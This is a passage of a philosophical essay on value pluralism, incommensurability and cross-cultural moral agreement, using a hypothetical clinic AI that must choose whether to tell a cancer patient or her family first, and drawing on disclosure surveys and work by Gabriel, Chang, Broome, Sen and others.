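# Finding shared values across cultures: value pluralism, incommensurability and different relations to technology

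## The question and a case to test answers on

People in different societies disagree about what is good, which rules of conduct follow from it, and what machines are for. Moral and political philosophers have long asked whether people who differ this much can still agree on some principles, and what their agreement would be worth. The question has become practical because people almost everywhere now use a few of the same technologies, whose designers have to settle, on purpose or by default, how those technologies will treat people with different views.

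A technology can favour some values over others even if it has no opinions. The philosopher Iason Gabriel gives the internet as an example in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Governments and providers have changed how the internet works in their own territories, but its original protocols and design principles still matter everywhere.

Chatbots that give personal advice are a more direct case. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and whether to question a doctor, to three language models on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the answers residents of the same countries had given to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion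 survey. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while the advice for Japan was more collectivist than the survey answers. The exact sizes deserve little weight because the two AI judges agreed only moderately and the survey items are loose stand-ins for the dilemmas (attitudes to divorce stand in for arranged marriage). The survey measure also places Japan as more individualist than the United States, which raises doubts about what it measures. Still, the study is some evidence that general-purpose advice isn't neutral, and that it is further from the values of some populations than others.

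### Values, norms, procedures and cultures

A value is something people consider good or worth protecting, such as privacy or loyalty. A norm is a rule for how to act in a kind of situation. "Do not read other people's letters" is a norm, and the value of privacy is one reason for it. People can share a value but follow opposite norms, which is a large part of why it is hard to say how much they disagree.

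The words "hold to be" matter in the definition of a value because they leave open whether anything is good independently of what people think. That question is disputed in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. Gabriel argues that designers don't have to settle it, because in practice they can only fit a machine to somebody's beliefs about value.

A procedure is a stated method for deriving principles from people's views, texts or reasons. Examples include a referendum and a committee that compares existing codes of ethics and writes down what they have in common.

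"Culture" is the least precise of these terms. The Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures* defines it as the shared meanings, values, rituals and ways of interacting that influence how people make sense of the world. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025) quotes a more mechanical definition from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, the "collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group from another. Both definitions start from what a group shares, which makes it easy to forget that one person can be Korean, Buddhist, Californian and a nurse, that groups change, and that their members argue with each other.

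Researchers who need a countable measure of culture often use nationality. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), a review of 57 papers on culture in AI language research, reports that 36% of them did so. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) objects that national borders hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences, and cites a test set that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. The word "culture" is still usable, but "culture X believes Y" is shorthand for a range of opinions, possibly a wide one, in some group at some time.

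### From the true theory to fair principles

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to human values. Gabriel divides it into a technical part (how to build values into a machine) and a normative part (which values, and who gets to choose them). For the normative part, he rejects the idea that philosophers should find the correct moral theory and engineers should then install it. His argument rests on four premises.

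Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any current moral theory captures the whole truth. Each of the main Western candidates either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known situation or leaves too much undecided. He adds that even someone who had found the true theory could probably not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, since, as the political philosopher John Rawls held, free people who reason well go on disagreeing about how to live. Building the theory into a powerful technology anyway would impose it on people who do not accept it, which he regards as a path to domination. He takes people to be free and equal, so he looks for principles that people in that position could reasonably agree on without giving up their other beliefs. The principles would cover only one subject, such as the conduct of AI systems.

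In the Future of Life Institute interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), Gabriel reverses the point about imposition. He suggests that someone alive today may already have the true moral theory while the rest of us refuse it, and asks how that person should treat us.

The argument doesn't require moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a culture or standpoint. A person can be certain that there is one moral truth and still think it wrong to force it on others through a machine. But the argument does depend on moral premises, including that people are free and equal and that domination is wrong. Someone who believes that elders or scripture rightly govern other people's lives has no obvious reason to accept these premises. Gabriel's starting point is still a moral commitment, though it is thinner than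 a full theory and more people might share it.

He then describes three ways to look for fair principles:

- An overlapping consensus is agreement on the same principles by people who each accept them for their own moral reasons.
- The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment about which principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society.
- Social choice combines the differing views of individuals into a collective decision, for instance by a vote.

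Building a different version of AI for each society may be simpler. Gabriel accepts this option up to a point, but he worries that some widely supported local practices are oppressive, that groups with different but decent moral outlooks would still come into conflict, and that advanced AI may be hard to divide into national versions. He has kept to the same general approach since. The abstract of his University of Oxford seminar, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), proposes that the right target for alignment is whatever principles come out of fair processes.

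### A diagnosis and a family

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to pass on test results. A scan shows that a woman's cancer has spread and that no treatment will cure it. Her son has asked the clinic to speak to him before anyone speaks to her. The assistant must decide whether to give the diagnosis to her or to her family first. The company that makes the assistant sells the same product to clinics in many countries.

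The case is invented but plausible. A test item for language models in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a 63-year-old with pancreatic cancer who feels hopeful, while new scans show rapid progression and the spouse waits anxiously outside the room. The task is to decide whether the doctor should disclose the full prognosis that day, and the possible answers include holding back some details to maintain hope.

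Families face the same decision when no machine is involved. In *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, 41 relatives of cancer patients in China described deciding together, negotiating with the medical staff, breaking the news themselves and adjusting what they said as treatment went on. *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life*, a review for American family doctors, notes that people may see disclosure of a serious illness as disrespectful, impolite or even harmful to the patient. The son in the example may care about his mother as much as a doctor who would tell her at once, sharing the doctor's value but not the doctor's norm about disclosure.

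In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (*JAMA*, 1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues measured how far Americans of different backgrounds disagree about this. They surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four self-identified ethnic groups. In private, an interviewer of the respondent's own ethnic background described a person whose cancer had spread and could not be cured, then asked whether the physician should tell the patient, whether the physician should tell the family, and who should decide about life-prolonging machines.

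| Share who agreed | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician should tell the patient the diagnosis | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| The physician should tell the patient that death is likely | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

In every group, at least 90% thought the physician should tell the family the truth, but respondents split over whether the patient should hear it too. Ethnicity remained the strongest predictor of their answers after the researchers accounted for education, income and experience of illness.

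Treating the table as a set of instructions would be a mistake, because views also varied within each group. Among Korean Americans, 47% favoured telling the patient the diagnosis and 53% did not, so an assistant that guessed a respondent's view from ethnicity would do little better than chance. Only 25% of Korean Americans aged 81 or older favoured telling the patient, compared with 52% of younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English-speaking Americans favoured it, compared with 60% of the rest.

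Studies from elsewhere support the same warning. In *To Tell or Not to Tell*, Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues (2019) questioned 250 cancer patients and 250 family caregivers at a hospital in India and found that the two groups' preferences differed significantly. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* reports that 90.5% of participants in Saudi Arabia preferred a straightforward disclosure of the diagnosis, though an outsider might expect families there to shield the patient. Only 36.3% of patients and 6.7% of clinicians supported disclosing a bad prognosis.

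The Los Angeles survey has limits that matter for the clinic. It covered older people in one urban region three decades ago, and the researchers filled quotas at the centres instead of drawing a random sample. The interviewers asked what a physician should do for "the patient", which may differ from what respondents would want for themselves. They did not ask who should be told first.

Blackhall and colleagues advised physicians to ask each patient, rather than follow a rule for each ethnic group, whether they want to receive the information and make the decisions themselves or leave both to their family. They argued that insisting on autonomy against a patient's deepest values may be another form of "doctor knows best". This is probably the most sensible advice available, but it takes a side, because it gives the patient the choice of who decides. And if the son believes that his job is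 to keep the news from his mother, a clinician who asks her whether she wants to know has already hinted that there is news.

### What a survey leaves open

Even if the survey had come out at 95% in every group, it would show only what people believe. A conclusion about what anyone should do also needs a moral premise, because factual statements alone do not yield a moral conclusion. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume.

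The history of cancer diagnosis shows why this matters in practice. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 study in which 90% of American physicians did not tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. Physicians were close to consensus in both years, but on opposite policies. Each policy may have suited the medicine of its time, or one of them may have been a mistake, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

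Gabriel applies the point to the whole world. Even if a study found that all people accept certain moral claims, one could still ask whether those claims are correct. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he suggests that past moral consensus may have turned out to be mistaken. Engineers can't avoid the problem by having a machine learn values from human behaviour, since someone must choose whose behaviour it learns from.

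He does think such studies are valuable, and finds it hard to see where else moral thinking would begin. Facts about what people accept become relevant once we adopt a premise such as "people should live under principles they can endorse." But this is in tension with another of his requirements, that a good process should cope with widespread moral error, because a process that faithfully reproduces what people endorse will also reproduce their errors.

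Three questions are easy to run together here, and the clinic helps to keep them apart.

**Do shared values exist?** This is a question of fact. Nearly everyone in the four groups agreed about telling the family, which suggests that the groups shared at least one norm.

**Can a procedure find shared values?** A poor method may miss common ground even where it exists. Blackhall and colleagues could report the agreement about families only because they had asked about families. A questionnaire limited to the patient's rights would have shown only the disagreement.

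**Does finding shared values give the result authority?** Even if everyone in Los Angeles wanted the family to know, the woman with cancer could still object that nobody had asked her. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an article in which Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raise this problem for three current methods: collecting judgments from a crowd, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow a written list of principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a morally controversial output is correct, or makes that output politically legitimate. On that view, the company behind the assistant could know exactly what most people prefer and still have no justification to offer the patient.

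## Plural values, incommensurable values and what a ranking can show

One way to justify an answer to the woman in the clinic is to weigh her say over her own life against her family's wish to protect her. This is possible, though difficult, if all values are forms of one thing. But if there are several distinct values, there may be no scale for comparing them, and it then matters how much a procedure can establish without one.

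### One value, several values, several moralities

Value monism is the view that there is one basic value and that anything else is good only because of it. In Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the standard example, that value is pleasure. A clinic that followed Bentham would estimate how much distress each way of breaking the news would cause, and to whom, and choose the way with the best total. Honesty and family loyalty would matter only to the extent that they changed the total.

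Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to one. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) says that one value reduces to another if having the first is nothing more than having the second. For example, a painting's beauty reduces to pleasure if being beautiful is nothing more than pleasing the people who look at it. A pluralist can say that a woman whose family deceives her for her own comfort has lost something, even if she never finds out and dies content. According to Chang, most philosophers find monism, the view that there is only one basic value, implausible. She adds that the dispute depends on how one counts values, and that philosophers have made little progress on that question.

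Pluralism is a view about how many basic values there are, while moral relativism, which is often confused with it, is a view about what makes a moral claim true. Someone living alone could still face several irreducible values, and a relativist could think that each culture has exactly one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 papers on building human values into AI, defines pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves, then adds that pluralism recognises values as "culturally relative". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The distinction between monism and pluralism also seems hard to apply, since the reviewers agreed only 54% of the time when they classified papers as monist, pluralist or unclear.

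Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who did most to bring value pluralism into political philosophy, insisted that he was not a relativist. He compared relativism to a difference in taste, where one person likes coffee, another likes champagne, and there is nothing more to discuss. But he thought that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy are objective and limited in number, and that people can understand why someone in a distant society would live for one of them even if they would not do so themselves. People who worshipped trees as symbols of fertility would fall within what he called a common human horizon, but people who worshipped trees merely because they are made of wood would not, because we could not understand what they were after.

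He gave two arguments for this. If all claims were true only relative to a standpoint, the relativist's own claim would be too, yet it is meant to hold for everyone. And if each culture lived in a sealed moral world, nobody could understand another culture, yet historians and travellers do so all the time, if imperfectly. The second argument is better, but it doesn't show that everyone shares the same values, because I can understand why a man wants revenge without thinking that revenge is worth having. The human horizon therefore includes all the aims we can understand, and there are many more of these than there are values that everyone shares.

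The philosopher David Wong accepts more relativism than Berlin did. In *Natural Moralities* (2006) he defends what he calls pluralistic relativism, the view that there is more than one true morality but many possible moralities are not true. He starts from the idea that people need morality to cooperate with one another and to guide each of them towards a life worth living. Given what human beings are like, a code that did neither would fail as a morality, and so would one with no norm of returning good for good. But quite different codes can be adequate, and Wong thinks these include some that centre on relationships and community and some that centre on individual rights.

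On this view, a doctor who tells the woman and a doctor who tells her son may both act rightly, each within an adequate morality. But Wong holds that an adequate morality cannot use falsehoods to justify subordinating some people, so it could not include a norm of sending women's results to their husbands because women supposedly cannot understand them. The weak point is his premise about the purpose of morality, since someone who believes that morality exists to carry out God's will has no reason to accept that premise or the limits he draws from it.

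Berlin and Wong both give us something to look for when we search for shared values, but they differ on what it is. If Berlin is right, two societies that rank justice and mercy differently are still choosing among the same real goods, and one of them may choose badly. If Wong is right, there may be no further fact about which ranking is correct, and what the societies share is mostly the problems that any morality has to solve.

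### No common measure

Berlin also called some values incommensurable, but it isn't easy to say what he meant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him notes many ambiguities in his account of pluralism. Chang takes him to have meant that values are incompatible, so nobody can have all of them in full. For example, someone who learns of a spouse's affair gains knowledge but loses happiness. Incompatibility is common and shows little about whether values can be ranked. Nobody can spend the same evening at work and at home, but one may clearly be the better choice.

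Chang recommends a stricter sense, which is also the one needed for most of the debate. Two values are incommensurable when they share no common measure by which one can be traded against the other. A common measure here means a cardinal scale, which has units. With such a scale we could say that honesty in this case outweighs comfort by twenty units, or is worth three times as much. An ordinal ranking gives only the order (first, second, third), without showing how far apart the items are.

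The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans found that no unit, however small, goes a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. The diagonal is still clearly longer than the side. Mathematicians now put both lengths on the scale of real numbers so, as Chang points out, the two do share a scale. But the case is a useful warning that two things can lack one sort of common measure and still have a clear order.

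Incomparability concerns options, the concrete things one might choose. Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Philosophers who believe in a further relation, parity, add that the options must not be on a par either. Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for options when neither is better and they are not equal, and others write "incommensurate" or treat all of these words as synonyms.

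Options can be comparable even when the values at stake are incommensurable, as the clinic case shows. Nobody can say how many units of family harmony one unit of honesty is worth, yet almost anyone can say that sending the woman's scan to her employer would be worse than sending it to her. A rule of priority can also produce a ranking without units. For example, someone might hold that a patient's right to know comes before any amount of comfort, which philosophers call trumping.

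Any comparison must also be made in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. "Family first" may be better than "patient first" for keeping the family together and worse for the woman's control over her last months. Asking which is better "full stop" makes no more sense than asking which of two sticks is greater without saying whether one means length or weight. This causes trouble across cultures when people compare the same options in different respects. If a hospital lawyer ranks the options by legal risk and the son ranks them by what a good family does, a difference between their rankings does not yet show that they disagree.

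### A small improvement

The small-improvement argument is the usual way to show that neither of two options is better than the other and that they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's version concerns a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and similar reasoning about preferences goes back to the 1950s.

Suppose someone who knows the family well compares two policies for the assistant. Under "patient first", the assistant tells the woman and then her son. Under "family first", it tells the son, who works out with the doctor how and when she will hear. Now suppose "patient first" is improved slightly by having a nurse phone the woman the next morning to answer questions.

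1. "Patient first" is neither better nor worse than "family first".
2. "Patient first" with the nurse's call is better than "patient first" without it.
3. "Patient first" with the nurse's call is still not better than "family first".
4. So "patient first" and "family first" are not equally good either.

If the two policies were exactly equal, anything better than one would be better than the other, just as adding a grain to either of two perfectly balanced bags tips the beam. The version with the call is better than "patient first", so it would also have to be better than "family first". That contradicts premise 3, so the two policies are not exactly equal.

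Premise 2 is easy to accept, since anyone who thinks a call would be intrusive can substitute a different small improvement. Premises 1 and 3 are more open to doubt. They rest on a careful person finding neither policy better, and on a phone call not changing her mind. But she may know only that she can't tell which is better. A kitchen scale that can't detect differences under five grams can show two bags as equal both before and after someone drops a paper clip into one, even if one bag was slightly heavier from the start.

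Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to cases where neither option is clearly better. If "family first" meant that the son never let his mother hear the news, many people who had been unable to choose would say that "patient first" is better. If it meant only that he heard an hour before her, so that he could be in the room when she was told, some would say that "family first" is better. The argument therefore doesn't support the claim that her autonomy and her family's care can never be compared.

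### What the gap might be

Some philosophers, including Donald Regan, think that in such a pair either one option is always better or the two are equal, and that we don't know which. On this view, premise 1 or premise 3 is false and nobody knows it. The view is attractive where more facts would help. The person judging the clinic's policies may not know how the woman would take the news, or whether the son would keep his promise to tell her. The view is less attractive if the person judging knows all this and is still stuck, because it is then hard to say what they still don't know.

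Raz accepts the argument and concludes that the options are incomparable, not just that we have yet to discover how they compare. He does not think this makes the choice irrational, since there are good reasons for each option and those reasons can justify choosing it.

For some cases, Raz also offers an explanation of why the comparison fails. Most married people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account they aren't ranking companionship above money, because a person who took the offer would not be making a mistake about value. Refusing to make the comparison is part of having that kind of relationship, and social conventions determine which relationships are of that kind. If Raz is right, people in different cultures may differ in which comparisons they are willing to make, as well as in how they rank things. For example,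 a son may feel that anyone who asks how much loyalty he would give up for how much disclosure misunderstands what being a son involves.

Chang explains these cases differently. Incomparability should run in both directions, but people who would never sell a friend would happily pay to gain one. They seem to rank friendship far above money, at least up to some very high price. I think her point works well for money but less well for the clinic, where both sides appeal to something people care about deeply and neither looks like the lesser value.

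Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, questions the assumption, shared by most others in the debate, that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equal. She calls this the Trichotomy Thesis and argues that there is a fourth relation, being on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative and they do not seem exactly equal, yet it would be odd to say that they cannot be compared.

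Chang's main argument uses a chain of small changes. In the clinic example, the chain starts with "patient first" and each step makes it slightly worse. The nurse isn't in the room, then the message comes in the evening, then at night. In the last version, the woman learns from a garbled text at three in the morning that she is dying. That version is clearly worse than "family first", so the two are comparable. Chang then relies on the intuition that, when two options are very different, a small change to one of them in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, each step back up the chain preserves comparability, and the original "patient first" is also comparable with "family first". But the small-improvement argument has already ruled out "better", "worse" and "equal" for that original version, so some other relation must hold.

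The argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Each link of the chain looks plausible too, but Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chain relies on vagueness in the same way, because "is comparable with" may have no sharp boundary. Chang foresaw a worry about vagueness, but Elson argues that her defence deals with only one of the two ways in which vagueness could undermine the argument. I find this objection hard to answer.

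The fourth reading explains incommensurability entirely as vagueness. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome begins by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Those at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those at the purple end definitely aren't, and some in between are borderline cases. The vagueness of "redder than" explains the borderline cases, so no new relation is needed. To define "definitely", Broome supposes that a vague word has many admissible sharp versions, called sharpenings, and that a statement is definitely true when it is true on all of them.

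Broome then turns to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Leaving was definitely better if the journey was easy and he could do much for the liberation, and staying was definitely better if he would probably die on the way. Between these extremes, it is not definite which was better, and Broome thinks nothing more can be said about it. In the clinic case, we could hold "patient first" fixed and vary how long "family first" keeps the woman waiting, from an hour to forever. For some waiting times, it would not be definite which option was better.

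Broome once supported this view with his "collapsing principle", which says that if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, and not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts that the principle has counterexamples and puts more weight on gradation. As the wait gets shorter, "family first" should get steadily closer to being better than "patient first". Vagueness explains this well, since "family first" is better on more and more sharpenings. A zone in which neither is definitely better nor worse, and they are definitely not equal, would interrupt the progression with a flat stretch. This argument is suggestive, but Broome himself calls it inconclusive, and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incomparable options entirely. The sceptics have a good case on a narrower point. Nicolas Espinoza,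 in *The small improvement argument* (2008), argues that the small improvement argument cannot by itself distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy.

| Reading | Is "patient first" better than "family first"? | What follows for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | There is an answer, but nobody knows it | More facts might settle it |
| Incomparability | No, nor is it worse or equal | Reasons support either choice, on Raz's view |
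| Parity | No, but the two are on a par | Either choice can be justified |
| Vagueness | Not definitely yes and not definitely no | It may be vague which choice is justified |

A company that sells a clinic assistant can probably manage without knowing which of the four readings is correct, since none of them justifies saying that one policy is better. The readings differ mainly in whether further inquiry could settle how the policies compare, which is a reason to find out more about the patient before concluding that nothing more can be said.

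### What several rankings have in common

So far we have considered one careful person judging the options, but a procedure for finding shared values has to deal with many people, who may disagree even if each has a complete and confident ranking. For such cases, the economist Amartya Sen has recommended what he calls the intersection approach, which keeps the comparisons on which all the rankings agree and leaves the rest unranked. In the resulting "shared ranking", one option is above another if and only if every party ranks it above the other.

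Take four options for the assistant.

- **A**: ask the patient beforehand whom to tell.
- **P**: tell the patient only.
- **F**: tell the family first.
- **N**: tell the employer.

The question in option A needs to come early, for example when she books the scan, so that it reveals nothing. Three invented parties rank the options, with ">" meaning "better than". A patients' advocate ranks them A > P > F > N, a family doctor A > F > P > N, and the son F > A > P > N.

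Four options make six pairs, and the table gives the option each party prefers in each.

| Pair | Advocate | Doctor | Son | Shared ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and P | A | A | A | A > P |
| A and N | A | A | A | A > N |
| P and N | P | P | P | P > N |
| F and N | F | F | F | F > N |
| A and F | A | A | F | none |
| P and F | P | F | F | none |

One option dominates another if the shared ranking places it higher. Every other option dominates N, so N drops out. A dominates P, so P drops out too, even though the parties never agree on how P compares with F. That leaves A and F, which the shared ranking doesn't order. The parties can agree for different reasons. The advocate may put A above P because some patients don't want to know, and the son may do so because his mother might name him.

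The method uses only the order in which each party puts the options, so it needs no scale and no measure of how strongly anyone feels. The rankings can also be incomplete. If the doctor found A and F impossible to rank, she could leave that pair blank and the result would be the same.

The shared ranking also never contains a cycle, although majority voting can produce one. If everyone ranks consistently and puts one option above a second and the second above a third, then everyone also puts the first above the third. A finite list of options therefore always contains at least one undominated option, so the method never eliminates every option.

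Its main weakness is easy to prove. Write R₁ for the set of comparisons that the first party accepts, R₂ for the second party's, and so on. The shared ranking of *n* parties is their intersection, R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ. Now let another party join. Any comparison that the larger group shares is one that every member accepts. The original members are among them, so the original group shared that comparison already. Hence

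R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ ∩ Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Adding a party can leave the set of shared comparisons as it was or shrink it. It can never enlarge it.

Adding one party can change which options are undominated. If an oncologist joins who thinks patients should always hear directly, with P > A > F > N, the parties no longer all rank A above P, so P is no longer dominated. If an employer joins the original three instead, with N > A > P > F, A > P is the only comparison on which everyone still agrees, and telling the employer becomes an undominated option. Nobody would accept that outcome. The calculation can't determine who counts as a party, so someone has to decide that before it begins.

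The shrinkage makes the remaining comparisons more informative. If parties chose their rankings at random and independently, the chance that all *n* parties agreed on a given pair would be 2 × (½)ⁿ. For three parties the chance is one in four, so they would agree on 1.5 of the six comparisons on average, compared with four in the example. For ten parties the chance is one in 512. Agreement across a large and varied group is therefore unlikely to be an accident, though the parties may agree because of a common source, and they may all be wrong.

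A new option can improve matters. Before anyone thought of A, the options were P, F and N. The parties agreed only that N was worst, and they were stuck between telling the patient and telling her family. All three preferred A to P. The son still prefers F, so the disagreement remains, but it is now about whether the woman or her family should decide. I suspect that much practical progress between cultures happens this way, with people finding an arrangement that none of them had originally considered.

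The shared ranking leaves A and F unranked against each other because the three parties disagree about them. Each party can compare the two, so the gap does not show that A and F are incomparable. Formally, this resembles Broome's account, on which a comparison is definite when all sharpenings agree, with parties here in place of sharpenings. But sharpenings differ over the meaning of a word, whereas when parties disagree, someone will think the final choice was wrong.

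### Does choosing bring the scale back?

The assistant has to act, and it cannot do both A and F. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that this is where pluralism becomes a problem for methods like the one above. He is criticising AI systems that optimise towards a fixed statement of human values. Engineers who take pluralism seriously can keep several objectives separate and retain every option that no other option beats on all of them. The intersection does roughly the same, with people in place of objectives. But the system must then pick one option, and Spizzirri sees three ways to do that. It can use a hidden weighting, which brings back the common scale. It can break the tie arbitrarily and give up the claim to follow human values. Or it can ask a human each time, which is too slow for a system that makes many decisions and leaves the is-ought gap open at every step.

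Smart and colleagues judged that 87% of the papers in their review used some form of utility maximisation, the approach Spizzirri criticises. It assigns each outcome a number and looks for the highest. Spizzirri is right that such a method needs a complete ordering, but he is too quick to say that value pluralism denies that one exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, pluralism alone does not entail that some options cannot be compared. A person can recognise five basic values and still rank every option she faces.

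The best reply to the objection uses Sen's distinction between two standards for a justified choice. Optimisation requires an option at least as good as every alternative, while maximisation requires only an option that is not worse than any alternative. A and F both meet the second standard, since the shared ranking shows that nothing on the list is better than either. Chang would object that a justified choice needs a positive relation between the options, so parity would be enough but incomparability would not. Still, requiring a positive relation is a weaker demand than requiring a common scale. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that parity cannot be modelled even by giving each option a range of values instead of a single number.

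A defender of the objection may answer that choosing A over F reveals a weighting, whatever the chooser says. An observer can invent weights afterwards that would have produced almost any single choice, but that doesn't show that the *rule* contains a scale. To test that, we need to look at everything the rule allows, using the small-improvement argument again. Suppose the rule allows both A and F, and that A⁺, a slightly better version of A, still does not dominate F, so the rule also allows both A⁺ and F. If the rule were maximising a score, A and F would need the same score, and so would A⁺ and F. A and A⁺ would then have the same score, which contradicts the agreed judgement that A⁺ is better and the rule's ban on choosing A when A⁺ is available. The rule therefore has no scale behind it.

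The charge of arbitrariness is harder to dismiss. The assistant has a reason to avoid P and N, so Spizzirri exaggerates if he means that nothing remains of the claim to follow people's values. But when one person hesitates between two careers, neither is worse by her own standards. In the clinic, F is no worse than A in the shared ranking, although the advocate and the doctor consider it worse. The shared ranking shows only what the group agrees on, so being told that F is "not worse" will not console a member who loses. That member needs some other reason to accept the final choice, such as a fair way of deciding, and a list of undominated options does not include a way of deciding.

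This matters more when the choice is repeated. A doctor who chooses between A and F decides for one family, but a company that sets F as the default for thousands of clinics gives families standing priority over patients. Calling that a tie-break would be misleading. The priority still isn't a scale, because it sets an order without setting a rate of exchange, but the patients affected may not care about the difference.

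The third way out, asking a human, looks better in this example than Spizzirri suggests. Under Option A, each patient is asked once, when clinics already ask for an address and a list of allergies. Spizzirri is right that the patient's answer alone does not close the is-ought gap. The advocate and the doctor would close it by adding the premise that her wishes should decide, which the son accepts only in part.

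Choosing repeatedly among undominated options can also lead to a bad result. Suppose the company starts with A⁺. A year later it switches to F, which is allowed because A⁺ does not dominate F. The following year it switches to plain A, which is allowed because F does not dominate A. Two permitted steps have taken it from A⁺ to something that everyone considers worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same problem for careers, along with some replies. One is that constant switching defeats the point of options that need commitment. John Broome's is that a person may change her mind if she disowns the earlier choice, but cannot sensibly endorse both decisions at once. A company can avoid the problem fairly simply by keeping a record of its choices and never adopting a policy that the shared ranking puts below one it gave up and could still choose.

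Spizzirri also argues that specifying a procedure instead of a list of values does not avoid the problem, because the procedure itself needs a justification and people disagree about procedures as well. This applies to the intersection, which gives each party a veto over every shared comparison, whether that party is the patient, her son or a stranger with a strong opinion. Someone who believes that elders or doctors should count for more will not accept that as a neutral starting point. Spizzirri limits his conclusion to closed specifications, which no longer change in response to the process they govern. A shared ranking need not be closed, since the parties can add options, revise their rankings and take the intersection again, but they would still be using a rule that some of them might never have chosen.

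## How far moral norms differ across cultures

As more parties join a shared ranking, they tend to agree on fewer comparisons. If the parties were the world's cultures, what they still shared would depend on how much those cultures disagree, which anthropologists and survey researchers study. Some report near-universal agreement about what is good, while others report that countries' values are moving apart. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the researchers asked different questions.

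### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It uses game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do, to identify seven kinds of behaviour that solve such problems. The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider these behaviours good.

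To test this, they searched an archive of ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living in a society. They used a standard sample of 60 societies from around the world, designed to limit the risk of counting neighbours with a common history as separate evidence. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, then recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

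"Is It Good to Cooperate?" reports 962 moral judgements of cooperative behaviour in ethnographic records from 60 societies, of which 961 were positive. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, where a person could win admiration by stealing openly, because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs in the records on the Chuuk described approval of respect for property.

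| Behaviour | Societies (of 60) in which the researchers found approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping kin | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

The low numbers at the bottom don't mean that the other societies lacked these values. The researchers found more of the seven in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, and for the Somali and the Khasi they found only one. They also counted fairness only when people settled or prevented a quarrel by dividing something, which excluded much general praise for sharing.

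This is good evidence against John Locke's claim, quoted by Curry and colleagues, that almost every moral rule is condemned by whole societies somewhere. An ethnographer who lived among people who despised courage or loyalty to kin would probably have written it down. But the score of 961 to 1 makes the agreement look firmer than it is, because some of it comes from the vocabulary. Coders were told to record approval if a paragraph merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights". And where people approve of taking a stranger's cattle, an ethnographer may call it raiding instead of theft, so the coder records no approval of theft.

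### Manners in ninety societies

Curry and colleagues relied on what ethnographers happened to record. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) asked people directly, though more about manners than serious moral questions. Their 25,422 respondents in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and arguing, would be in ten situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a party. Each person rated only some of the 150 combinations.

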